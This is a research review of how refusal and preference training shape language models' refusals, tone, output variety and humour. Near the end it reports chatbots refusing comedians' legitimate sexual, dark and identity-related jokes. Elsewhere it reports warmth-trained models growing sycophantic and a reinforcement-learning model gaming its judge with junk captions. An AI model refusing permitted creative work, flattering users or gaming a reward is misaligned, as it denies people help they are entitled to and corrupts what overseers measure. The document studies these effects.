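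If harm signals affect refusals, the parts that are specific to one category could matter as well. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, studied these parts in three models. They wrote matched pairs of prompts in 11 categories, such as a request for a plan to grow illegal cannabis indoors and the same request about tomatoes. They used the pairs to find a harm direction for each category, v꜀, and a general harm direction, g. They then removed the overlap:

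u꜀ = v꜀ − (v꜀ · ĝ) ĝ

Here ĝ is g scaled to length 1, and u꜀ is the part of the category's direction at right angles to general harm.

Adding some of these category-specific parts to the activations for harmless requests made the models more likely to say that the requests could cause harm. The parts for hate and adult content had the largest effects in all three models. Some parts also caused refusals, but this pattern varied more between models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the part for hate raised judgements of harm by 61 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1% of harmless requests. The part for illegal activity raised judgements of harm by 5 points but made it refuse 7%.

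These results are consistent with Zhao and colleagues' claim that judging a request harmful and refusing it are different processes. They also show that a single shared direction doesn't explain every refusal, since a signal specific to one category can cause refusals too.

Park and colleagues also found that adding one of these signals usually made the activations in later layers more like the general harm direction, even though they had removed all overlap with that direction at the layer where they added the signal. Training a model to react more strongly to one category could therefore affect its refusals in others, even if the categories look separate at one layer. The study didn't train any models, so this is only a possibility.

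### Measurements that follow training

These measurements come from models that had already learned to refuse many kinds of request. The most direct way to see how refusals spread would be to compare the same model before and after it learns one narrow set of refusals. A few studies come closer to that comparison than these measurements do.

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) compares versions of the open model OLMo from successive stages of training. The base model seldom refused, and the researchers found almost no working refusal direction in it. The direction was present after fine-tuning, and later stages largely preserved it. But the stages used different data and methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one dataset or method, or of the refusal examples in the data.

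Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on up to 400 examples of answering harmful requests. The models began to accept such requests, but a measure of how they represented harm hardly changed. Training on additional refusals might also change whether a model refuses without much effect on how it represents harm, but the study didn't test that.

Son and colleagues trained models on both safety refusals and admissions of ignorance. Teaching safety refusals first substantially reduced the models' general abilities and the accuracy of their knowledge, while teaching them second largely avoided this. The overlap between the two refusal directions can't by itself explain why the order mattered so much.

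The most direct test used very small models. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer models to copy either the first or the last symbol of a short string, depending on the examples in the prompt. They trained some models on both tasks equally throughout, and others mostly on one task at first, with a gradual shift to an equal mix.

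Models trained on an equal mix used the same component for both tasks. When the researchers disabled it, accuracy fell to 52% on one task and 43% on the other. In models that started with an unequal mix, disabling the same component reduced accuracy to 2% on one task but left it at 99% on the other, so these models used more separate parts for the two tasks.

The researchers then trained each model to refuse one task, while a tenth of the examples still asked for the other task. Models with a shared component often refused the permitted task too, especially early in this training, while models with separate components rarely did. In both types, the refusals used the components that had already been doing the tasks.

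The order of the original training could have affected refusals in other ways, but models with more separate components refused the permitted task less often across many training settings. This was also true of the few equal-mix models that had developed separate components. This is good evidence that shared components can make refusals spread, but the models only copy symbols, so the results don't establish how large the effect is in an assistant.

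## How does preference training change a model's tone?

Preference training makes a model's answers more alike and can give them a uniform tone, even when the training includes no harmful requests. Fine-tuning on example answers can have similar effects, and in some models it causes most of the loss of variety.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

RLHF rewards a model for answers that judges would like, but penalises it for moving far from the model it started as, called the reference model. It looks for the model π that maximises

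E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to request x, E is the average over requests and the answers that π gives, and π_ref is the reference model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the same answers. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as their behaviour becomes more different. The constant β sets the size of the penalty.

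This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β)

The new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). Suppose the reference model begins 10% of its answers to a request with a reassuring phrase, and these answers earn a reward that is 1 higher than all the others. With β = 0.5, their weight is 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74, compared with 0.9 for the other answers, so their probability rises to 0.74 / 1.64 ≈ 45%. With β = 0.25, their weight is 0.1 × e⁴ ≈ 5.46, and their probability rises to about 86%.

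A reward difference of 1 is a fairly clear preference. Under a common assumption in reward modelling, judges prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)), which is 73% when A's reward is higher by 1. If judges chose the reassuring answer only 55% of the time, the difference would be about 0.2. With β = 0.05, even that slight preference would raise the phrase from 10% to 86% of answers, the same effect as before.

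The formula describes the best possible solution, and real training may stop well short of it. Preference training mostly strengthens habits that the reference model already has. For example, with a reward difference of 1 and β = 0.25, a phrase that the reference model uses once in 10,000 answers would rise only to about 0.5% of answers.

A single reward usually combines many qualities. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, write it as a sum with one term for each trait:

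log π*(y | x) = log π_ref(y | x) + (1/β) Σ log cᵢ(x, y) + constant

Here cᵢ scores how strongly an answer shows trait i, such as helpfulness, safety or formality. This assumes the traits are independent, which is a simplification. Some terms may be for traits that nobody meant to reward but that happened to be common in the preferred answers. A term for formality can affect the answer to almost any request, whereas a term for refusing harmful requests should only matter when a request is harmful.

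### Why judges favour familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that judges have a general preference for familiar text, which they call typicality bias. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have seen before, and that they judge easily processed text to be truer and better. The researchers therefore model the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + noise

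Here r_true is how good the answer really is. The base model's probability for the answer measures familiarity, and α is the strength of the bias.

To test this, they used HelpSteer, a public dataset that rates each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They collected 6,874 pairs of answers, where both answers in a pair responded to the same request and had the same correctness rating. They then measured how probable each answer was under two large base models. The more probable answers tended to have higher helpfulness ratings. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with the other.

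Putting this reward into the solution above gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If several answers are equally good, only the first factor matters. Suppose a base model has three equally good ways to open a letter of condolence, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If α is twice β, then γ is 3, and the probabilities become 78%, 17% and 5%. The most common opening becomes even more common, although no judge thinks it is better than the others.

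The HelpSteer result is good evidence that judges favour probable text, but it doesn't show how much this affects any real model. Answers with equal correctness ratings can still differ in quality, and a clearer answer may be both more probable and more helpful. In that case, part of α reflects a sensible preference. The estimates also depend on HelpSteer's rating scale and on the average probability per token, so they can't simply be combined with the β of another training run.

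Typicality bias could explain bland prose, because it makes common phrasing more common. It explains disclaimers less well, since an ordinary recipe doesn't end with a warning to consult a professional. A model that adds such warnings more likely learned them from its fine-tuning examples or from judges who liked caution.

A model can still give less typical answers after training. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that asking models for several answers with their probabilities, instead of a single answer, made the models' creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied. This recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. People also rated pairs of poems and stories produced this way as less similar than pairs from ordinary prompts.

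*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports an extreme case of the same gap. Models asked to choose evenly among several options gave the same one more than 94% of the time. For some choices, the favoured option's score was more than 14 natural-log units above its rival's, or odds of over a million to one. The paper traces this to the training that teaches models to follow instructions.

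### Where models lose variety

In an early study, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that RLHF made summaries less varied. Skobelev, Fithian and Han point out in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) that the same study found no meaningful difference in variety when models followed general instructions. This suggests that the effect depends on the task.

The effect also depends on the training data. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed three 7-billion-parameter versions of the open model Olmo 3 from the same base model through each stage of training. They had each model answer every prompt in 15 tasks 16 times and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

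The Think version, which reasons before it answers, was fine-tuned on about 2.3 million examples written by two other models. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model and was then trained on 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. Both then had direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. After DPO, both had reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that a program can check. RL-Zero had only reinforcement learning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

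| Version | Fine-tuning | Preference training (DPO) | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

In both versions, Think and Instruct, fine-tuning reduced variety more than preference training did. Almost all the loss in Think came from fine-tuning it to imitate two models. Preference training reduced variety more in Instruct than in Think, and Instruct still had more to lose. Someone who compared only a base model with a finished assistant would have attributed the whole drop to preference training.

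The versions differ in several ways besides the breadth of their data, so the study can't prove that imitating only two models caused Think's large early loss. The reasoning format is not the cause, though, because making the Think models answer without reasoning first did not restore their variety.

The models lost variety in meaning but not in wording. When Think wrote stories, its score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Sixteen stories from the base model contained the equivalent of about 7 distinct ones, compared with about 2.6 for either finished assistant. A reader who saw only one story would not notice this loss, and might well prefer the finished assistant's story. GPT-4.1-mini, comparing the stories in pairs, chose the finished assistants' over the base model's more than 97% of the time. The judge may also favour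 familiar text, but a gap that large probably reflects a real improvement.

Some of the lost variety consists of wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues checked this on tasks with verifiable answers by measuring variety among the correct answers alone. By that measure, 38% of the drop in variety remained on short programming problems and 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of an answer. Tone has no equivalent of a correct answer, so it is harder to say how much of the lost variety was worth keeping.

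### Fine-tuning that adds variety

Fine-tuning can also make answers more varied. Skobelev and colleagues measured variety by the chance that two independent answers to the same question match. If the probabilities of the possible answers are p₁, p₂, …, this chance is

C = Σ pᵢ²

They divided the model's value of C by the value for people. Suppose people are evenly split between two answers, so their C is 0.5. A model that gives one of those answers 90% of the time has C = 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and the ratio is 1.64. A ratio above 1 means that the model's answers are less varied than people's.

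The researchers fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models from Google and Alibaba on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. After about 3,000 examples, all four models stayed within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. With fewer examples, fine-tuning could move a model further from the human level. Qwen3.5-2B's ratio started close to the human level on a survey of American adults, rose to 2.22 early in training, and then recovered.

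The two Qwen models' solutions to programming problems were initially more varied than people's, while the two Gemma models' were less varied. Fine-tuning on people's solutions moved all four models towards the human level of variety.

This study used supervised fine-tuning on human answers, with no preference training, and measured opinions and programs rather than tone, but it helps explain the Olmo results. A model that learns from enough examples matches their variety, so examples from thousands of people should produce more varied answers than examples from two models. Whenever judges favour familiar text, however, the model that preference training aims for gives less varied answers than the reference model. More preference data would give a more precise estimate of the judges' tastes, but it wouldn't restore the variety.

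### How little data it takes to set a tone

A small part of the training data can change a model's manner. Bhalla and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B and Dolci, the public training data for Olmo 3. They worked with one trait at a time, such as cheerfulness, formality, conflict avoidance or overconfidence. They rewrote the answers to 5% of the fine-tuning prompts to show the trait. For 5% of the preference prompts, they created new pairs in which the preferred answer showed the trait and the rejected one was neutral.

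This was enough to produce every trait they tried, both on Alpaca's general instructions and on a second set of prompts, though some traits were much more common on one set than the other. Preference training alone can hardly teach a trait that the model almost never shows, as the formula for π* would suggest, so the researchers also changed the fine-tuning answers.

Bhalla and colleagues taught a manner of answering ordinary requests, and their experiment makes it plausible that a modest number of examples could change a model's tone. Refusals often make up a similar share of a training set, but the experiment didn't test them. A model that sees a stern tone only in replies to harmful requests can learn to keep it for those requests, especially if the other 95% of its examples are friendly.

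### Training models to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) of the Oxford Internet Institute, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tried to change the tone of models' training answers without changing their content. They took 1,617 ShareGPT conversations, containing 3,667 answers by ChatGPT, and had GPT-4o rewrite each answer in the voice of a close and supportive friend. The set included refusals so that the models wouldn't unlearn them.

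The researchers used the rewritten answers to fine-tune five models already trained as assistants: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B and GPT-4o. To check that the models had become warmer, they measured whether each answer was more likely after words such as "My friend said" than after words such as "The stranger said". Human raters also found the fine-tuned models' answers warmer.

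The warm models made more mistakes than the original models, whose error rates on four sets of factual questions ranged from 4% to 35%. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points. It grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 when the user suggested a wrong answer.

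The effect varied greatly between models. On plain questions, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell by 0.25 points and Mistral-Small's by 15. The largest drop was 27.5 points, for Qwen when a user was both sad and wrong.

To check whether fine-tuning itself caused the errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained cold versions of three of the models on the same conversations, with the answers rewritten to be brief and neutral. These versions were at least about as accurate as the originals. The warm and cold answers may differ in more than warmth, since the cold ones were also meant to be more direct. Even so, the comparison is good evidence that the style of the training answers affected the models' accuracy as well as their tone.

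Asking for warmth in the system prompt had a smaller and less consistent effect. Qwen became less accurate, but Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy on plain questions rose by about 4 points.

### Whether warmth and refusals are linked

Models trained to be warmer refused AdvBench's harmful requests at similar rates to the original models, though they should have refused less if coldness and refusing were parts of the same trait. Harmless questions are a better test, and a preprint of the same study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), gives refusal counts for these. The table shows the counts before and after warmth training, out of about 14,000 answers per model in each of the first three columns and 2,675 in the last.

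| Model | Medical | Trivia | Misconceptions | Conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 633 → 50 | 18 → 80 | 184 → 66 | 67 → 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 708 → 56 | 45 → 61 | 129 → 50 | 65 → 66 |
| GPT-4o | 40 → 35 | 3 → 4 | 130 → 80 | 3 → 5 |
| Mistral-Small | 60 → 91 | 14 → 147 | 94 → 261 | 9 → 60 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 32 → 64 | 7 → 93 | 266 → 124 | 1 → 23 |

The medical results for Llama-3.1-70B are consistent with a link between tone and refusal. After warmth training, its refusals fell from 4.5% of answers to 0.4%, while the cold version refused 5.1% of the time (710 answers). Fine-tuning alone therefore doesn't explain the drop. Llama-3.1-8B showed nearly the same drop, but it had no cold version for comparison.

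The other results don't follow this pattern. Medical refusals rose in Mistral and Qwen, and trivia refusals rose in all five models. On common misconceptions, refusals fell in four of the models, but the cold versions of Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen (125 and 171 refusals) also refused less often than the originals, so warmth can't be the only reason for those drops. Across all the questions, warmth training cut Llama-3.1-70B's refusals from 902 to 208, raised Mistral's from 177 to 559, and left Qwen's almost unchanged.

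The researchers' method of counting refusals makes the numbers less reliable. They searched each answer for phrases such as "I can't", "as an AI" and "I do not have". A warm answer that says "I can't imagine how hard this is" would count as a refusal, which might explain some of the increases. A search for "I do not have" would miss an answer that begins "I don't have", and the instructions for the warm answers asked for contractions. The count also mixes safety refusals with admissions of ignorance. These problems could badly distort the small counts, but they are less likely to explain a fall from 633 to 50.

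The missing refusals could also have added to the warm models' errors. Ibrahim and colleagues left refusals out when they calculated accuracy on medical questions, so a model that stopped refusing hard questions would get more of them wrong. Even if every new answer were wrong, this would raise Llama-3.1-70B's medical error rate by about 4 points.

Tone and refusals can affect each other in some models, but they don't lie on a single scale from cold and strict to warm and permissive. Training the helpful-only models in the earlier study not to refuse made them colder, which is further evidence against such a scale. The warmth study only changed the tone and counted refusals. Measuring the effect of refusal training on tone requires the reverse experiment.

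### What harmlessness data adds

Preference training doesn't always strengthen refusals. When Bhalla and colleagues trained models on Dolci's preference pairs, the models became easier to jailbreak and more sycophantic than they had been after fine-tuning. If these models' tone changed during preference training, stronger refusals would not explain it.

A clean test of harmlessness data would use two copies of the same model. One copy's preference training would include extra pairs that favour refusing harmful requests, and the other's would include the same number of extra ordinary pairs. Researchers would then compare the hedging, warmth and moralising in the two copies' answers to ordinary requests.

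Bianchi and colleagues varied only the number of safety examples but did not measure warmth or humour. Del Pinal and colleagues varied only the principles behind the safety answers. Their subordinate model hedged heavily, which suggests that the content of safety answers can affect a model's manner regardless of how many there are. Both studies used supervised fine-tuning.

In RLHF, harmlessness data could also change a model's tone through the reward model. Judges who compare answers to harmful requests will often prefer the more cautious one. If the reward model learns to reward cautious wording in general, it will also score answers to harmless requests slightly higher when they include disclaimers. Bhalla and colleagues' formula would then include a term for caution in every answer. With β = 0.1, an extra reward of 0.2 would raise the share of answers with a disclaimer from 10% to about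 45%.

Researchers could test this without training an assistant. They could train two reward models, one with the harmlessness comparisons and one without, and use both to score pairs of harmless answers that are identical except that one has a disclaimer. If the disclaimer raised the score more with the first model, the harmlessness data would be the likely cause.

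## Does this training make models less funny?

There is little direct evidence that safety training makes language models less funny, though some researchers blame it for the stale or predictable jokes that models often tell. Most studies of humour have either tested finished assistants or trained models to be funnier, and neither approach shows how refusal training changes a model's jokes.

### Why jokes are a demanding test

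A joke depends on surprise, but a language model learns to write what is likely to come next. *Getting Serious about Humor* (2024) suggests that this is why the models it tested struggled to write jokes. They could do better than hired workers at the reverse task, editing a satirical headline until it stopped being funny, which often takes no more than swapping a surprising word for a likely one. If this explanation is right, models would struggle with jokes even without being trained to refuse requests.

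Whether a joke is funny also depends on the audience. When the same researchers asked new raters to judge tweets that earlier raters had labelled as funny, they found only 48% of them funny.

Preference training favours answers that most judges accept, which puts divisive jokes at a disadvantage. Suppose that 30% of judges love a strange joke and 70% prefer a mild pun. Under the usual assumption about how judges choose, the pun's reward is higher by log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. If β, the penalty for moving away from the reference model, is 0.25, the best solution multiplies the pun's odds against the strange joke by e^(0.85/0.25) ≈ 30. The judges record only which joke they prefer, so how much the 30% enjoyed the strange joke doesn't affect its reward.

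Many jokes also risk offending someone. Judges who dislike that risk will mark such jokes down, even if the training includes no harmful requests.

### Three early studies

In early 2023, Jentzsch and Kersting asked ChatGPT for a joke about a thousand times for their paper *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (2023). They used ten general prompts, such as "I would love to hear a joke", and started a new conversation each time. Over 90% of the 1,008 jokes were versions of the same 25, all of which are easy to find online. The four most common jokes made up about half of the total, and the top one was about a scarecrow who wins an award for being "outstanding in his field". At these rates, someone who asked for ten jokes could expect at least three matching pairs.

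More specific requests produced newer but weaker jokes. When Jentzsch and Kersting asked for a joke about machine learning, ChatGPT wrote that an algorithm crossed the road "to get to the other side of the training data set".

In *How funny is ChatGPT?*, Gorenz and Schwarz (2024) got a much better result from ChatGPT 3.5. *Think you're funny?* (Gersema, 2024), an article from the researchers' university, describes the design. ChatGPT and 105 people responded to the same nine prompts, which asked for a new meaning for an acronym, an answer to a line such as "A lesser known room in the White House", or an insult about an awkward situation, such as a friend's terrible singing. The raters didn't know who had written each joke. Nearly 70% of them rated ChatGPT's jokes as funnier overall, and a little over 25% preferred the people's. In a second experiment, 200 raters found ChatGPT's satirical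 headlines as funny as real ones from *The Onion*, which employs professional comedy writers.

The 70% is a share of raters, not of jokes. If ChatGPT's jokes were only slightly funnier on average, most people who rated many of them could still prefer ChatGPT.

In *Humor in AI*, Zhang, Jain and colleagues (2024) used a harder test, *The New Yorker*'s weekly contest to write a caption for a cartoon. They had Claude 3 Opus write ten captions for each cartoon and compared them with the ten human captions that the magazine's readers had rated highest. Crowd workers preferred Claude's captions 34% of the time. The magazine's former cartoon editor preferred them 1.6% of the time, and said the human captions were better phrased and more concise.

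These results are compatible because the prompts and the human competitors were so different. A well-worn joke about a scarecrow fits any general request for a joke, but not a question about rooms in the White House. ChatGPT's competitors in that test were ordinary people who had to be funny on demand, while Claude's were roughly the best 0.2% of the 6,000 or so entries the caption contest receives each week. When a version of GPT-4 compared Claude's captions with mid-ranked entries, it chose Claude's for 88% of the cartoons.

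The *Onion* result fits less neatly, since professionals wrote those headlines. ChatGPT had real headlines to imitate, which may have helped.

### What newer models do

*Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models on Cards Against Humanity, a party game in which players complete a sentence with the funniest of several cards, many of them crude. The models were Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4. Each chose among ten cards in 4,947 rounds that people had already played online. The researchers ran every round twice, with the cards in a different order the second time, for a total of 9,894 rounds.

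| Comparison | Same card chosen (%) |
|---|---|
| Random choice and human player | 10 |
| Model and human player | 13–18 |
| Two different models | 21–45 |
| The same model, twice | 50–63 |

Fettach and colleagues conclude that the models have partly converged on a shared sense of humour that differs from people's. This conclusion is weaker because the data include only one person's choice per round, so we don't know how often two people would have agreed. If people often disagree about which card is funniest, even a model that always picked the most popular card would often fail to match the player.

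Always picking the card that had won most often in other games matched the player's choice 19% of the time, and a more complex statistical model did only slightly better. People's choices are therefore hard to predict, but the five language models still did worse than this simple rule, which ignores the sentence the card completes.

Some of the agreement between models has little to do with humour. DeepSeek favoured the third card in the list and Grok the last. When the researchers predicted each model's choices using only the cards' positions and subjects, they were right 17% of the time for GPT and 36% for Grok.

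Fettach and colleagues suggest that safety training may conflict with the game's transgressive humour, but they had no versions of the models without that training for comparison. Their results were also mixed. All five models picked fewer cards about politics and identity than people did, but four picked more about sex and bodily functions.

SemEval, an annual competition for language-processing systems, tested in 2026 whether systems could write jokes, which choosing a card doesn't show. Each system had to write a joke about a given headline or with certain words in it, in English, Spanish or Chinese, and people chose the funnier of two systems' jokes. *Imfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Tikhonov and Ivanov, 2026) describes the system that came first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish. The system used two Claude models and GPT-5 to generate associations and turn them into 50 candidate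 jokes for each item. A separate model, trained on people's choices between jokes, then picked the best one.

Tikhonov and Ivanov argue that current models can easily produce plausible jokes, and that the hard part is telling which ones an audience will like. Their success in the competition is consistent with this, but the contest only compared whole systems. It doesn't show how much the selection step contributed, or whether the winning jokes were as funny as a person's.

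### Training models to be funny

Developers can use preference training to reward funny answers instead of cautious ones. If this training doesn't make a model funnier, refusals can't be the reason.

Zhang and colleagues tried this with Mistral-7B, an open model that could already follow instructions. They fine-tuned it on captions from the contest, then trained it further on pairs of captions with clearly different reader ratings, using either RLHF or DPO. They also had the original model write many captions and kept those that the reward model scored highest. The table shows how often GPT-4 models picked each version's captions over mid-ranked contest entries for 91 cartoons. A higher score in the last column means the captions differed more in meaning.

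| Version | Wins, all ten captions (%) | Wins, best caption only (%) | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26 | 13 | 0.53 |
| Original model, best captions kept | 36 | 10 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuned | 14 | 8 | 0.58 |
| Fine-tuned, then RLHF | 25 | 13 | 0.60 |
| Fine-tuned, then DPO | 31 | 30 | 0.71 |

Fine-tuning made the captions worse, which the researchers attribute to the many unfunny captions in the data. RLHF only returned the model to its original level. After DPO, the model won more than twice as often as the original when the best captions were compared, but it still lost most comparisons. GPT-4o, without special training, won 87% of the comparisons of all ten captions.

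Training on preferences also made the captions more varied, though it usually makes assistants' answers less varied. The captions from DPO scored nearly as high for variety as the contestants' captions, which scored 0.75. Zhang and colleagues suggest that DPO helped because its data contained many different human captions for each cartoon.

In *HumorGen*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) started with better training jokes. They had two large models write 24 jokes for each of 1,200 prompts, in six comic styles such as the cynic's and the absurdist's. Llama-3.3-70B then ranked the jokes by comparing them in pairs. The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on the ten best jokes for each prompt, then trained copies of the fine-tuned model with two kinds of preference training. One was DPO, on 6,000 pairs of high-ranked and low-ranked jokes. The other, which they call O-GRPO, used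 all 24 jokes for each prompt and gave more weight to higher-rated ones.

Llama judged the models' answers to 400 new prompts. The ratings use the Elo scale from chess, on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

| Model | Rating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1,336 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen | 1,128 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen, then DPO | 1,124 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen, then O-GRPO | 1,071 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,059 |
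| Original Qwen | 643 |

All of Qwen's improvement came from fine-tuning. DPO made no reliable difference, though a second judge rated it slightly higher than fine-tuning alone. O-GRPO did worse than fine-tuning alone with both judges. With Llama as the judge, the gap was 57 points, which means the fine-tuned model's jokes would beat the O-GRPO version's about 58% of the time.

The loss may come from the design of O-GRPO rather than from preference training in general. O-GRPO weights each joke in proportion to exp(A), where A is how many standard deviations the joke's rating is above the average for that prompt. This weight is always positive, so the model also learns to imitate the worst jokes, though less strongly. The fine-tuned model had imitated only the ten best. Ajayi and Mitra instead attribute the loss to a few very good jokes, which raised the average so much that most of the others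 counted as below average.

### When the judge is also a model

Most of these results depend on language models' judgements of humour, and there are good reasons to doubt those judgements. Ajayi and Mitra had three people compare 60 pairs of jokes, and Llama agreed with their consensus on 35 of them (58.3%). They call this well above chance, but if guessing would match half of the pairs, a result at least this high would occur by luck more than one time in ten. The pairs contained only good jokes, which made the test hard for people too. All three people agreed on just 31.7% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen at random.

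The same problem affects another of Ajayi and Mitra's experiments, in which they trained the model further on 998 jokes by a stand-up comedian and its rating fell from 1,084 to 653. They think the jokes worked badly in writing because the comedian wrote them to perform. The judges' taste could also explain the drop, since Llama had selected the jokes used in the model's earlier training.

Tikhonov and Ivanov tested a model judge against people's choices on three sets of jokes. When they simply asked a language model which of two jokes was better, its answer matched the human choice 41%, 32% and 37% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They don't explain why the judge did worse than chance. The judge may have favoured jokes that people disliked, or the researchers may have counted ties and unusable replies as errors.

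Their own preference model did much better. It compares jokes on 17 traits, such as wordplay and exaggeration, and learns from human choices how much each trait matters. On three sets of jokes, it matched people's choices 83%, 64% and 77% of the time. But a version trained on Reddit votes matched only 52% and 51% of choices on the other two sets, because what Reddit users like was little help in predicting other people's choices.

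*Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals*, a master's thesis by Lange (2026), gives an example of training a model against an unreliable judge. The judge was trained on *The New Yorker*'s caption ratings, and when given two new captions, it picked the one readers preferred about 65% of the time. Lange fine-tuned a small Qwen model on human captions, then used reinforcement learning to raise its scores from this judge. Some versions also received a reward for captions that were both surprising and relevant.

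Small training steps hardly changed the model, and more than 70% of its captions stayed exactly the same. Larger steps could raise its scores, but the model ended up giving all 44 test cartoons the same junk caption, such as repetitions of the word "sorry". The judge scored such captions higher than the model's earlier, normal ones. When Lange added junk captions with a score of zero to the judge's training data, the judge became worse at comparing real captions and still gave some of the junk higher scores.

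Forty-six people ranked three captions for each of 20 cartoons. They put the human caption first 66.4% of the time, the fine-tuned model's 18.9% and the reinforcement-learning model's 14.7%. The judge had picked the models' captions over human ones about 60% of the time. It clearly overrated the models' captions, although the two results aren't directly comparable because the participants saw only human captions from the top 10%.

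A general reward model may have been trained on few comparisons between jokes. If it is as unreliable about humour as Lange's judge was, ordinary preference training could make a model's jokes worse even without rewarding caution.

### Has safety training made models humourless?

Ajayi and Mitra describe an "alignment tax" on humour, meaning that training makes models safe and helpful but also makes their jokes predictable and boring. They present this as background and don't test it. The idea is plausible, and the repeated jokes of early ChatGPT seem to support it.

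A direct test would have people rate a base model's jokes before and after safety training. None of these humour studies did this. They either tested finished assistants, which had been through other kinds of training as well as safety training, or rewarded models for being funny.

The closest evidence is the Olmo 3 study by Karouzos and colleagues. The finished assistants wrote less varied stories than the base model, but a model judge nearly always preferred the assistants' stories. Jokes might change in the same way, becoming better written but less varied. The study didn't measure humour or the separate effect of refusals, and people didn't rate the stories. Comparing ordinary assistants with their helpful-only versions would be a more direct test.

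Comparing a model before and after training could mislead if the prompts differ. A base model doesn't reliably answer requests, so researchers usually show it some examples first. If those examples are good jokes, the base model may seem funnier than the trained model, which received only the request.

Differences in size also make it hard to compare models. For *A Confederacy of Models* (2023), people rated stories by 12 models. A few models scored about as well as human writers on humour, while the rest, including ChatGPT 3.5 at 3.3, averaged 3.4 or less. The paper suggests that understanding humour may emerge only in larger models, though each model had just ten humour ratings. A newer assistant could therefore be funnier than an older one because it is larger, even if its safety training made it less funny than it would otherwise be.

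These comparisons also depend on how the jokes were chosen. The human jokes have often been selected by editors or audiences, as Tikhonov and Ivanov point out, while a model's jokes usually haven't. A loss of variety matters more when someone will pick out the best joke. Suppose that 5% of the different jokes each of two models can write are very funny. If one model writes 50 different jokes, the chance that at least one is very funny is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%. If the other model's 50 jokes include only five different ones, the chance is 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%. Raters who saw one joke at a time would give both models the same average score, but a comedian looking for one good line would find the repetitive model much less useful.

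## What happens to satire, dark humour and jokes about identity?

Language models sometimes refuse to help comedians write legitimate jokes, especially about minority groups, yet they also write jokes that rely on stereotypes. The evidence for both problems doesn't show whether refusal training causes either.

### What comedians reported

For *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), Mirowski, Love and colleagues held three-hour workshops with 20 professional comedians who already used AI in their work, ten in person at the Edinburgh Festival Fringe in August 2023 and ten online. The researchers worked at Google DeepMind, and two of them also performed comedy with AI.

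Each comedian spent about 45 minutes writing alone with ChatGPT or Google's Bard, aiming for material they would be comfortable presenting. They then filled in questionnaires and joined a one-hour group discussion. One questionnaire, the Creativity Support Index, rates a writing tool from 0 to 100 on qualities such as enjoyment and whether the results were worth the effort. The chatbots averaged 54.6, on a scale where 50 is mediocre and 90 is excellent.

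Most of the comedians enjoyed the exercise, but most were not proud of the result. They found the writing bland and full of old clichés, like "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist". Several said that a chatbot could supply the structure of a sketch but that they had to add the jokes.

The comedians also complained that the chatbots wouldn't help with sexual material, dark humour or offensive jokes. One said that a chatbot treated dark material as a sign of suicidal thoughts and stopped helping. Others objected that the moderation came too early. Comedians usually start with rough material and later cut whatever is unfunny or cruel, but a refusal prevents them from starting this process with the chatbot.

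The most serious complaint was about identity. When one comedian asked for a comic monologue about Asian women, the chatbot replied that it was committed to "a respectful and inclusive environment". Another participant pointed out that it would write a monologue from the perspective of a white man. A third had to avoid the terms "white supremacy" and "terrorist", which made it harder to write about subjects that matter to many people of colour.

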